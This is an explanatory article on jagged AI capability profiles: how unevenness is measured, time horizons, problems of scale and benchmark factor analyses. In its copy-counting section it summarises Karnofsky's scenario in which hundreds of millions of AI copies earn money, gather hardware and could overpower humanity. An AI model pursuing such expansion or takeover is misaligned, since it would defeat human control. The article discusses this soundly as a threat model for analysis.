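# Whether AI capabilities become more even as models scale

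## What is an uneven capability profile, and why does it matter for counting AI copies?

An AI model's capability profile is its level at each of a set of skills, usually stated relative to people. Researchers call a profile uneven, or jagged, when those levels differ widely, as when a model beats most experts at one skill but does worse than an ordinary adult at another. Most of the debate concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, such as the newest models in OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini series.

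Claude Fable 5.2, an Anthropic model of late 2026, is a current example of an uneven capability profile. Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School asked it to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, an essay in Mollick's newsletter One Useful Thing, reports that the model did the research, design, writing and code for a site with a piece on each of the 35 major works on Auden's list. Mollick thought the work would have taken people months, and he found no major errors when he checked it. But the first version was a joyless fifteen-week course with tests, the next was a children's game with bells to ring, and the model didn't notice either problem on its own. Mollick admits that he cannot always tell whether the model lacks taste or his request was vague.

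*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google, tested 18 models on 544 elementary prompts, such as counting the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when a model had to be right on every repeat and every close variant of a question. Models of this generation have also helped produce formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the mathematics of fluids. The researchers kept only seed questions that at least one of five recent models had got wrong, so the scores show that gaps in basic ability exist but provide little evidence of how often an ordinary user meets one.

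### From Moravec's paradox to "jagged intelligence"

The observation is much older than chatbots. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, trace it to Moravec's paradox of 1988, which holds that high-level reasoning takes computers relatively little computation, while low-level perception, which people manage without effort, takes a great deal. They also cite OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3, which could handle complex language tasks after seeing a few examples but could not do simple arithmetic reliably. Perception is still a standard example of failure, though arithmetic no longer is. Visual questions accounted for 73% of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues recorded. Stanford's AI Index for 2026 describes a leading model that solved graduate-level physics questions but read analogue clocks correctly only about half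 the time, according to Exame's *IA resolve questões de nível PhD, mas erra ao ler um relógio* (2026).

The word "jagged" entered the discussion through *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, September 2023), which reported a randomised trial with 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group. On 18 realistic consulting tasks within the AI's ability, consultants who used it completed 12.2% more tasks than a control group, worked 25.1% faster and produced results more than 40% higher in quality. Those who had started below average improved on their own earlier scores by 43%, and the others by 17%. On another task, which the researchers selected because it lay outside the AI's ability, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer than those without it.

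One hand-picked task is not enough to estimate how much of a consultant's work is beyond the model's abilities. But the result does suggest that skilled professionals could not tell when a task was beyond the model, since the tasks it could and could not do looked about equally hard. The study holds up better as research than as a description of current AI. Harvard D^3's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) notes that *Organization Science* published it in March 2026, when the AI in it was about three years old.

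The phrase "jagged intelligence" spread after Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, used it on 25 July 2024. He noted that the best models could solve complex mathematics problems but give the wrong answer when asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. *Phrase* (O'Toole, 2026), a note on the American Dialect Society's mailing list, records that Mollick, a co-author of the consultants study, replied three minutes later with a link to the study, and that Karpathy acknowledged he might have come across it before.

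### Uneven compared with people

A model's capability profile is uneven when its performance relative to people varies from skill to skill. Most people find it harder to multiply two long numbers than to recognise a friend, and a model with the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses as people would count as smooth. Morris and colleagues would also call a model smooth if it trailed people by the same margin at everything. They compare models with groups of people because no single person is equally good at every skill. The choice of group matters because a model may be well above the average adult at programming but below the average programmer. Their jaggedness index is the standard deviation of a model's human-normalised scores across skills.

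People are uneven, but their unevenness has a structure that models need not share. Karpathy, quoted in Metz (2026), *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate*, contrasts models with the human brain, in which he says knowledge and problem-solving abilities are "all highly correlated" and grow together from birth to adulthood. That overstates how tidy human development is, but the correlation is well established. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, a standard finding of psychometrics called the positive manifold.

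This is why tests of people are useful. A contributor to *Current limitations of LLMs*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, says that an employer could reasonably expect someone with a top score on the SAT, the American college entrance test, to be a competent remote worker. The contributor argues that this inference fails for a language model once developers have trained it specially on the tested skill, or even just given that skill a lot of attention. The score then predicts little about the model's other abilities. Metz gives an example of the surprises that result. Anuradha Weeraman, a software engineer in Sri Lanka, told several chatbots that he had to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive, and they told him to walk.

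### Benchmarks, time horizons and scale

Most evidence about capability profiles comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers can use to test many models in the same way. Percentages from different benchmarks are not directly comparable, however, because 80% on a hard test may take more skill than 95% on an easy one.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page the evaluation organisation updates as it tests new models, instead uses human working time as the unit. METR has over a hundred software tasks, and for most of them it paid skilled professionals to do the work and recorded how long they took. It runs an AI model on each task six times and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time. The time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes with a given probability,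 usually 50% or 80%. The doubling time is the calendar time the best models' horizon takes to double. With a doubling time of four months, a one-hour horizon would grow to eight hours in a year.

An eight-hour horizon describes how difficult a task a model can manage, measured by how long the task would take a person new to the project. The tasks are self-contained and come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The figure does not mean that the model can work unattended for eight hours, or that it can do a day's work in every job. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude, so one may be a thousand times as long as another. Its current tasks also cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

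The average also hides unevenness within a single field, even among tasks that take a person a similar amount of time. GPT-5, released in 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had results that varied from run to run on the rest.

"Scale" can refer to three different quantities. Model size is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, of which GPT-3 had 175 billion. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Compute spent on answering is the computation a trained model uses to answer a question, which increases if it reasons for longer before replying. Developers can increase this without changing the model, and the effect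 may differ by skill. Kelly and colleagues found that more reasoning helped far less on visual questions than on text and symbolic ones.

None of the three is the same as being a newer model. A later release may differ from its predecessor in size, both kinds of compute, training data and methods, and the tools around it, so a better score does not by itself show what scale contributed. According to The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*, Karpathy distinguishes between people who formed their opinion on the silly mistakes of older free chatbots and people who use the latest models with capable software around them. Combining the two groups' accounts makes AI capabilities look very jagged, but part of that jaggedness is only the gap between older and newer models.

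### The copy-counting argument

A trained model is a set of numbers in a file, and anyone with the file can run as many copies as the available computers allow. Training a model takes far more computation than running it, so the computers that trained it can then run a great many copies. Some writers estimate the size of an AI labour force by counting each copy as a worker.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave a worked version in 2022 on his blog, Cold Takes, in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He wanted to show that AI need not be cleverer than people to overpower them if it could outnumber them. His example supposes that around 2036 someone builds a system that can do more or less any intellectual task a person can do when working remotely from a computer. He takes his quantities from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, a forecast of how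 much computation such a system would need, and adjusts them to fit an early arrival: 10^30 FLOP to train the system and 10^14 FLOP per second to run one copy. The rest is division:

10^30 FLOP ÷ 10^14 FLOP per second = 10^16 seconds ≈ 317 million years

Karnofsky rounds this to 300 million years of running time, or "several hundred million copies for about a year each". He says this is more than a thousand times the staff of Intel or Google, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. He treats this number as a starting point, since the copies could earn money to rent more hardware and do research that lets the same hardware run more copies.

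The arithmetic is right, given the inputs. The result measures total working time, so the same amount of computation could instead run 1.2 billion copies for three months. The calculation also assumes that the developer still has the computers after training, or can pay for the same number elsewhere. The computation needed to run each copy matters just as much. If each copy needed a hundred times as many operations per second, because it had to reason at length before every step, only about three million copies could run for a year.

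None of this changes the premise that one copy does what one worker does. Karnofsky explicitly assumes this about a future system, so the unevenness of present models does not refute him. The premise becomes a problem when someone applies the calculation to a real model with uneven capabilities.

Jobs are bundles of tasks, and Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago, says in Metz that AI will automate some tasks in a job and leave others to the worker. Suppose a job consists of ten tasks of equal length and a model can do nine. A person who does the tenth can then keep ten such jobs going, so output per person rises at most tenfold, whether a thousand copies are running or a billion. More copies do not help with the tenth task because every copy of a model has the same weakness, whereas in a human workforce a colleague can often cover what one employee does badly.

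Mollick's trial of Fable 5.2 came close to this situation. He told the model to launch a business that would need no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. It screened 22 ideas, read public agendas from 201 city and county governments and wrote a plan that would have impressed him from a team of MBA students. He stopped before it could take anyone's money, partly because he did not know how well it would handle sales and marketing. He guessed that a few hours of human work a week would fill the gap. Other weaknesses affect more central parts of a job. According to thezvi in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what the user wanted. Each account is one person's judgement of a new release, but they describe similar gaps.

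A count of copies can also understate how much work they could do. METR finds that AI agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so a copy may be worth several workers on its strong skills. How many workers a copy of an uneven model is worth therefore depends on the kind of work. In *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a self-described non-specialist replying to Karnofsky on the Effective Altruism Forum doubts for a similar reason that hundreds of millions of copies would be broadly useful outside certain sectors, but still finds the takeover conclusion plausible. Morris and colleagues hypothesise, without labour-market data, that very jagged systems will tend to complement human labour, while smoother ones may have little effect until they become cheaper than people and then replace them quickly.

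Metz writes that by April 2026, many of the weaknesses that Karpathy and others had pointed out in 2024 and early 2025 were gone, and Imas said that "the valleys in the technology are closing". Morris and colleagues, however, expect jaggedness to last. Both could be right, since weak skills can improve while strong ones improve faster. If weak skills improve as fast as strong ones, a copy might stand in for a worker fairly soon after it masters the easier parts of the job. If they don't, the number of copies could grow for years while people remain the bottleneck.

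## How is unevenness measured, and what counts as narrowing?

Weak and strong skills have to be put on the same scale to tell whether the weak ones are catching up. In January 2026, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a formula for this that uses people's scores on each test as the common reference.

### The jaggedness index

The formula relies on the standard deviation, which describes how widely a set of numbers spreads around its average. For each task, Morris and colleagues work out how many human standard deviations separate the model from the human average:

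z = (model's score − human average) ÷ standard deviation of human scores

They then clip the result at a limit C, for which they suggest 3 as an example. Any z above C counts as C, and any z below −C counts as −C. Without a limit, one vastly superhuman skill could dominate the whole calculation. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the clipped scores across all N tasks:

J = √[ (1/N) × the sum of (clipped z − mean clipped z)² ]

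J ranges from 0, for a perfectly smooth profile, to a maximum of C. To compare successive models, Morris and colleagues subtract the older model's J from the newer model's. A negative result means the newer model has a smoother profile.

The worked example uses two generations of Google's Gemini and two tests, AIME and ARC-AGI-1. AIME is a 15-question American mathematics contest for strong secondary-school students. ARC-AGI-1 consists of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few coloured grids and applies it to a new one.

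| | Human average | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | z | Gemini 3 Pro | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (AIME 2025) | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 1.99 | 14.25 | 2.29 |
| Visual reasoning (ARC-AGI-1) | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% | −1.02 | 75% | 0.47 |

For Gemini 2.5 Pro in mathematics, the sum is (13.20 − 6.24) ÷ 3.5 = 1.99. None of the four values reaches the limit of 3, so clipping changes nothing here. With only two tasks, J is half the distance between the two z-scores:

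Gemini 2.5 Pro: J = (1.99 + 1.02) ÷ 2 ≈ 1.50

Gemini 3 Pro: J = (2.29 − 0.47) ÷ 2 = 0.91

The index falls by about 0.60, while the average z-score rises from 0.49 to 1.38. The newer model is better at both tasks, but its scores are more even because it gained about 1.5 standard deviations in visual reasoning and only 0.3 in mathematics.

Morris and colleagues present this as an illustration of the method, not a finding about Gemini. They do not endorse the two benchmarks as the right ones, and they leave measuring real models to later research. Two tasks are far too few to describe a general-purpose model, and comparing two consecutive generations is not enough to establish a trend.

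### Which tasks, and which people?

J depends heavily on the mix of tasks. If a model scores 2 on every mathematical task and −1 on every visual one, a profile with five tasks of each kind gives a J of 1.5. With nine mathematical tasks and one visual task, the same model has a J of 0.9.

Researchers could reduce this problem by choosing a list of skills in advance, but several lists are defensible. Morris and colleagues discuss cognitive abilities, which psychologists sort into roughly ten to twenty broad categories, and practical skills, for which official catalogues run from 232 work activities to about 14,000 separate skills. They also consider the tasks people use AI for, though that list changes with the economy. None of these lists has good tests for every item. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, find large gaps in test coverage of attention,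 learning, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge of its own thinking). A profile built from available benchmarks will therefore provide little information about several abilities that could be weak.

The choice of human comparison group matters just as much. In the Gemini example, the human mathematics scores come from contest entrants, whom Morris and colleagues count as experts, while the visual scores come from people in general. Suppose ordinary adults had sat the contest instead and averaged one correct answer, with a standard deviation of half a question. These figures are invented, but most adults would surely get very little right. The two models' z-scores in mathematics would then be 24.4 and 26.5. Without clipping, J would rise from 12.7 to 13.0, so the newer model would look slightly more jagged. With z-scores clipped at 3, both mathematics scores would become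 3 and J would fall from 2.01 to 1.26, so the newer model would look less jagged.

Random error also increases the spread of scores, so an index built from short or noisy tests will tend to overstate unevenness. Burnell and colleagues warn that a model can give very different results when it repeats the same task, and they want every capability estimate to include its uncertainty.

Their own proposal avoids mixing human groups by giving the same tasks, under the same conditions, to an AI system and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The resulting profile shows what percentage of those adults the system beats in each of ten faculties, such as perception, memory and reasoning. The profiles they have published so far are hypothetical. They would also test the whole system, including any built-in tools, whereas the index of Morris and colleagues compares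 a model without tools with unaided people. A built-in calculator can make up for weak arithmetic without any change to the model, so the two approaches may give different results for the same product.

A percentile also stops being informative once a system beats everyone in the sample. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, propose a scale that continues further up. They set the difficulty of a question by the share p of the world's population that would answer it correctly:

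difficulty level = −log(p), to a base B

With a base of 10, one person in ten can answer a level 1 question and one in a thousand can answer a level 3 question. Romero and colleagues estimate a separate base for each of 18 dimensions of ability and knowledge, so that a level means the same thing in each. Relative to people, current AI models score higher on the knowledge dimensions than on the others.

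However, nobody has tested a random sample of the world's population. Romero and colleagues instead start from existing results, such as those from the international school tests PISA and TIMSS, and ask a language model to estimate how the whole population would have done. They checked the method by predicting a full sample's results from those of its subgroups, and the best versions made only small errors. That is encouraging, but a sample of schoolchildren is still very different from the world's population. Romero and colleagues also left out questions that require pictures, so their scales cannot show whether visual skills lag.

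### Saturated tests

A test is saturated when the best models score so close to its maximum that it no longer separates them. If the test for the strong skill saturates first, its score stops rising while the weak skill's score keeps rising. The profile then appears to even out, even though the strong skill may be improving faster than before.

The Gemini example was already close to this point. Gemini 3 Pro scored 14.25 out of 15 in mathematics, where a perfect score would give a z of 2.50, so it could gain at most 0.21 standard deviations. In visual reasoning, where a perfect score would give a z of 1.57, it could gain 1.10. Any later model with nearly full marks on both tests would probably look smoother, however much its mathematics had improved. Every model with perfect scores on both would have the same J, about 0.47.

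These maximum scores also show that the percentiles in the example are rough. Morris and colleagues place Gemini 2.5 Pro in about the bottom 16% of people for visual reasoning by assuming that human scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. The same curve would put almost 6% of people above a perfect score on ARC-AGI-1, which is impossible.

Harder tests can reveal the hidden differences, but they need new human baselines. Romero and colleagues point out that a baseline for an old benchmark isn't much use once a harder one replaces it. Changing the test also changes J even if the models stay the same, so a fair comparison requires running the older models on the new test too. Tests that are too hard also hide differences, because a model that scores zero on two of them may be close to solving one and far from solving the other.

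### Four meanings of "narrowing"

Even with perfect tests, people can disagree about whether a gap is closing because they mean different things by "closing". Suppose a model's time horizon is 64 minutes on tasks that use skill A but only 1 minute on tasks that use skill B, and both horizons double every 4 months. After a year, each has doubled three times. The last column of the table shows what happens if B's horizon doubles every 3 months instead.

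| | At the start | After a year, same pace | After a year, B faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill A | 64 minutes | 512 minutes | 512 minutes |
| Skill B | 1 minute | 8 minutes | 16 minutes |
| Difference | 63 minutes | 504 minutes | 496 minutes |
| Ratio of A to B | 64 | 64 | 32 |
| Lag of B behind A | 24 months | 24 months | 20 months |
| B's shortfall from an 8-hour task | 480-fold | 60-fold | 30-fold |

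The lag is the time between A reaching a level and B reaching the same level. Going from 1 minute to 64 takes six doublings, which is 24 months at A's pace if A also grew at that pace in the past.

When both skills grow at the same pace, the difference becomes eight times as large, while the ratio and the lag don't change. Yet B gets much closer to any fixed human threshold it hasn't already passed. It would reach 8-hour tasks in just under three years. By then, A would handle 512-hour tasks, or about three months of full-time work. *On Jaggedness* (2026), an essay that compares ways of judging AI by its best and worst performance, makes the general point that by the time a very uneven system's worst skill reaches human level, its other skills will be far above it.

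In the faster case, A starts six doublings ahead and B gains one doubling on A each year, so B catches up after six years. Although B gains on A in doublings throughout, a chart in minutes would show the gap widening for more than five and a half years and then closing within about five months.

The two skills would meet at a horizon of nearly 17 million minutes, or about 140 years of full-time work. It wouldn't be sensible to extend a trend that far in a forecast, but the calculation shows that catching up may matter little in practice. B's horizon would pass 8 hours after 27 months and a full working year of 2,000 hours after a little over four years, long before it matched A's.

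For the copy-counting argument, a skill's distance from human level is usually more informative than the difference between two skills, because a copy's weakest skills only have to be good enough for the job. J measures only differences between skills, in human standard deviations, so it would stay the same if a model passed human level by improving equally on every skill.

### Capability has no natural unit

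Minutes are a good unit for task length, but it is much less clear that they measure capability. In *General capability*, an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in August, Lewis (2026) argues that no existing measure of AI capability is an interval scale. On an interval scale, a one-unit step always represents the same amount, as one degree Celsius does for temperature. A small increase in a benchmark score may reflect a large increase in capability, or the reverse.

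For example, METR gives Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% time horizon of 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, one of 719 minutes. If each minute were an equal unit of capability, the 426-minute gain would be a bigger advance than all the progress in computing up to Opus 4.5. Lewis reasonably finds this implausible. Measured in doublings, the gain is a more believable 1.3, which fits Lewis's suggestion that the time people need rises exponentially as tasks get harder for them. But doublings still measure how long tasks take people, and each doubling may not be an equal gain in ability.

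Whether a gap is closing can depend on whether it is measured in minutes or in doublings. In the faster case above, the gap between the time horizons of A and B grows from 63 to 496 minutes in the first year but shrinks from six doublings to five. Both measurements are correct, but they don't show whether the gap in capability grew or shrank.

The percentage of questions a model gets right is even harder to justify as a natural unit. An earlier forum post, *AI benchmarking has a y axis problem*, gives the example of FrontierMath, a collection of 300 difficult mathematics problems, where a gain of 20 percentage points means solving 60 more problems. The model could have improved broadly at mathematics, or it could have learned one technique that solves 60 similar problems.

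Other sciences have the same difficulty. Pedersen, Kellen and colleagues (2025), in *Discourse on measurement*, call a statement meaningful only if it stays true or false on every scale that suits the quantity being measured. They describe a memory experiment in which people learned a list of words well or badly and then tried to recall it after a short or a long wait. The longer wait lowered the recall rate by 0.16 for the well-learned list and by 0.30 for the badly learned one. The larger fall doesn't show that memory itself faded more, because equal losses of memory strength could produce those unequal falls in recall. Similarly, a gap in benchmark scores can narrow while the gap in the underlying capability stays the same.

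Changing a test's scale can overturn conclusions from real data. Bond and Lang (2012), in *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K-3*, re-examined reading tests that American children took in their first years of school. In one survey, the gap between white and black pupils grew from 0.25 standard deviations in kindergarten to 0.61 in third grade on the published scale. Bond and Lang rescaled the scores without changing the order of any two children. Some of the new scales showed no growth in the gap, and others doubled it. An AI trend based on a few benchmark scores deserves at least as much caution.

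### Comparisons that survive a change of scale

Stretching the scale can change whether a gap appears to grow or shrink, but some comparisons hold on every scale that preserves order. Suppose capabilities A and B are measured on the same scale, and both improve while A stays ahead. Stretching the top of the scale magnifies A's latest gains and can make the gap grow, while stretching the bottom magnifies B's and can make it shrink. If B overtakes A, the reversal appears on every order-preserving scale. *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times*, a paper on how to analyse psychological measurements, states this rule in statistical terms: rescaling can remove a difference in trend between two lines that don't cross, but it cannot undo a crossing. The gap also shrinks on every such scale if A stays the same while B improves towards it, though a saturated test can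 hide A's improvement.

Stretching the scale of a map-reading test also does not change the date when a model first matches the median adult. The lag between two skills, measured as the time between the dates when a model reaches the same mark on each, therefore does not change either. Two skills with different tests can share a mark if the same group of people takes both tests, because a researcher can then find when the model passed that group's median on each. Researchers need to state the mark, because one skill could trail another by two years at the level of the median adult and by six months at the level of an expert.

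Education researchers have developed methods for this kind of comparison. *Metric-Free Measures of Test Score Trends and Gaps with Policy-Relevant Examples* (Ho and Haertel, 2006) compares groups using graphs and statistics that stay the same under any order-preserving change of the test's scale. Percentiles have this property, which is an advantage of the profiles that Burnell and colleagues propose. But Bond and Lang caution that percentiles introduce their own scale, which treats every step in rank as equal. A rise from the 50th to the 60th percentile of people would count the same as a rise from the 89th to the 99th, though the second may take far more skill.

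Claims about AI's unevenness often combine statements that depend on the measurement scale with statements that don't. *On Jaggedness* asserts that the gap between AI's best and worst performance is growing, because the ceiling is rising while the floor remains well below human level. The essay gives no measurements and no unit for the gap, so its growth is hard to check. It is easier to test whether the worst skills are still below human level, since that requires only a list of skills and the same tasks for the AI and a group of people.

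## Do scores on different tests rise together?

If the models that do best at mathematics also do best at programming, science questions and office work, then one number per model can describe most of the differences in their benchmark scores. Researchers call this number the general capability factor. A strong general capability factor doesn't show that AI skills are becoming more even, because skills can rise together while the gap between them grows.

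### How researchers reduce a table of scores

Researchers start with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The most common way to analyze it is principal component analysis. Researchers usually first rescale every column to an average of zero and a standard deviation of one, so that tests with widely spread scores don't dominate. They then give each benchmark a weight and add up each model's weighted scores. The first component is the set of weights, whose squares add up to one, that makes these totals vary most between models. The next component does the same for the variation left over.

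The more closely the columns agree, the more the first component explains. If every pair among K benchmarks has the same correlation r, its share of the variance is:

share = [1 + (K − 1) × r] ÷ K

If 12 benchmarks were uncorrelated, the first principal component would explain 1/12 of the variance in standardized scores, or about 8%. It would explain 54% if every pair had a correlation of 0.5, and 82% if every pair had a correlation of 0.8. Random scores can also show some apparent structure, so researchers use parallel analysis, which compares each component with those from random tables of the same shape.

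In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), the research organisation Epoch AI applied this method to benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. It filled in each missing score with an estimate from the five most similar models, which probably strengthens any pattern the benchmarks already share. The first component accounted for about half the variance. Epoch AI lists the 12 benchmarks that make up 80% of the component's weight. All 12 weights are positive, ranging from 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath to 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

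Another component was borderline significant in the parallel analysis. Its largest positive weights were on agentic tasks, which take a model many steps, such as simulated office work or operating a computer. It had negative weights on two visual tests and on the hardest FrontierMath problems. The five highest-scoring models on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI named it "Claudiness".

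A borderline component could be due to chance, but the pattern has partly held up. According to Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), most generations of Claude have done better at software engineering than their overall level predicts. The shortfall in mathematics may be closing, since the math scores of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within one point of their general scores.

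### Models released years apart inflate the correlations

Epoch AI also compared 15 benchmarks in pairs using rank correlations, which measure how similarly two tests rank the same models. The median correlation was 0.73 across all pairs, 0.79 for pairs from the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories, such as a coding test and a mathematics test. A model's rank on one test therefore predicts its rank on a test from another category almost as well as on one from the same category.

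Epoch AI warns that some of this agreement comes from comparing models released years apart, which will rank in the same order on almost any test. METR's time horizons, for example, cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Newer models are usually more capable overall, and *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), a study of AI prices and quality, reports a rank correlation of 0.88 between release date and estimated capability across 757 models.

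One remedy is to compare only models from the same period. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) did this with four tests of general knowledge, mathematics and programming. The first component explained 92% of the variance in scores among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% among those from April to September 2024, and 64% among later ones. Krakauer interprets the fall as a sign that models became more specialised after the arrival of models trained to reason at length.

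However, the three groups contained only eight, seven and four models, and Krakauer calls the results provisional. With four models there can be at most three components, so the first would be large even if the scores were random. The best models were also close to full marks on some of these tests by late 2024. When scores bunch together like this, small random differences affect the ranking more, and correlations fall even if the underlying skills are still as closely linked.

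Krakauer also removed the common factor from a set of five tests and found that 7 of the 10 remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. The method itself can explain this average, so it need not mean that models trade one skill for another. The five tests had nearly equal weights, so each model's remaining scores must add up to about zero, and a model that is above its own general level on one test must be below it on others. If the remaining scores vary equally across the five tests, this alone makes the average correlation −1/4.

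*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used a larger sample of 96 model configurations on 12 benchmarks, taken from a public leaderboard in July 2026. A configuration is a model at a particular reasoning setting, so some models appear more than once. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, and the first component explained 79.4% of the variance.

The models in the sample still had different release dates, so Zhu removed each benchmark's trend over time. Zhu then used factor analysis, a related method that considers only the variation that benchmarks share. With the trends removed, the main factor's share of this variation fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for the change is wide, from a fall of about 33 points to a rise of about 5. Parallel analysis still supported only one factor. This is the best available evidence that models of similar age share a common factor, though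 that factor may be weaker than the raw correlations suggest. The analysis does not cover visual skills, because Zhu left out the only benchmark with images to avoid losing too many models.

A single factor left out some information that helped predict scores. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid professional work or tasks with many steps, and Zhu predicted each of them from the other 11. A simple average of those 11 scores explained 77% of the variation, and a version with three factors explained 81%. The three-factor version did better than the average with linear prediction methods but worse with tree-based ones, which fitted the data less well.

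### What changed since the first factor analyses

Early studies often found several factors. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) identified three, which it labelled comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. The language-modelling factor came mainly from tests of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) found that a few components captured most of the variation among publicly accessible models. The largest was general capability, followed by reasoning and then programming. Within each family of models, the components rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute.

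Newer studies tend to find one dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor explains 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks. Its data come from the same leaderboard operator as Zhu's, so the two results are not fully independent. They also don't show that AI skills have merged since 2023, because the tests have changed and the number of factors depends on the rule for keeping them. Zhu, for example, cites another 2026 study that found eight factors in 60 models.

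The common factor also appears to reflect something different in newer data. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed 19 kinds of task on a leaderboard of open models and found a dominant factor that tracked model size. Adjusting for size lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48. Developers rarely publish the size of today's frontier models, so Zhu adjusted for release date instead, which is a much vaguer explanation than size.

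### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) turns the common factor into a score for each model. It uses a method from educational testing that can compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Each model has one capability value, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet's capability at 130 and GPT-5's at 150. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and reports scores for 264 models.

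The index is useful because individual tests saturate and many pairs of models have few tests in common. But *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the ECI, acknowledges that one number cannot cleanly capture a model's capabilities and says it uses one for simplicity. The paper found that Claude models scored higher than predicted on a coding benchmark and that several scored lower than predicted on a visual one. Epoch AI's *FAQ* adds that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI even if it is very capable in its own field.

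The ranking of skills can change even when the index predicts scores perfectly. Epoch AI gives the example of ARC-AGI and WeirdML (a set of unusual machine-learning problems), which both have a difficulty of 145.4.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |

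One number determines both scores, yet the WeirdML score goes from 14 points above the ARC-AGI score to 13 points below it. Epoch AI also publishes separate versions of the index for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that these versions cannot show whether fields improve at different rates, because the method scales them all to rise at the pace of the general index.

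### A strong common factor does not show narrowing

The scores below are invented. They are in human standard deviations from the human average, the same unit as the jaggedness index. In both cases, the mathematics score rises by one standard deviation a year across four successive models. The spatial score rises slowly in one case and quickly in the other.

| Model | Mathematics | Spatial skill, slow | Gap | Spatial skill, fast | Gap |
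|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0 | −1.00 | 1.00 | −3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2024 | 1 | −0.75 | 1.75 | −1.5 | 2.5 |
| 2025 | 2 | −0.50 | 2.50 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| 2026 | 3 | −0.25 | 3.25 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The difference between mathematics and spatial skill more than triples in the slow case and halves in the fast case. Yet the two skills have a correlation of exactly 1 in both cases, and the first component explains 100% of the variance.

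Rescaling the columns hides the contrast. All three columns of scores become −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, because rescaling removes both the level of a skill and its speed of improvement, which together determine whether a gap is closing. A rank correlation discards even more information, since it equals 1 whenever every new model improves on the last at both skills by any amount.

A skill can also be missing from the common factor. The ADeLe Team, researchers who promote a rival method that scores models on 18 predefined abilities, point out that factor analysis detects only differences between models. An ability that every model has, or that every model lacks, therefore never appears as a factor. They also criticise Epoch AI's analysis for relying mostly on reasoning and mathematics benchmarks. An ability that few of the benchmarks measure would carry little weight in the analysis.

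Models can have only one to three underlying capabilities and still be jagged, though the ADeLe Team argues that it is inconsistent to believe both. Jaggedness describes a model's strengths and weaknesses relative to people, whereas these factors describe how models differ from one another. If every model had the same lopsided profile and newer ones were better at everything, the data would show one factor and a great deal of jaggedness.

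### One underlying ability, or many paid for separately?

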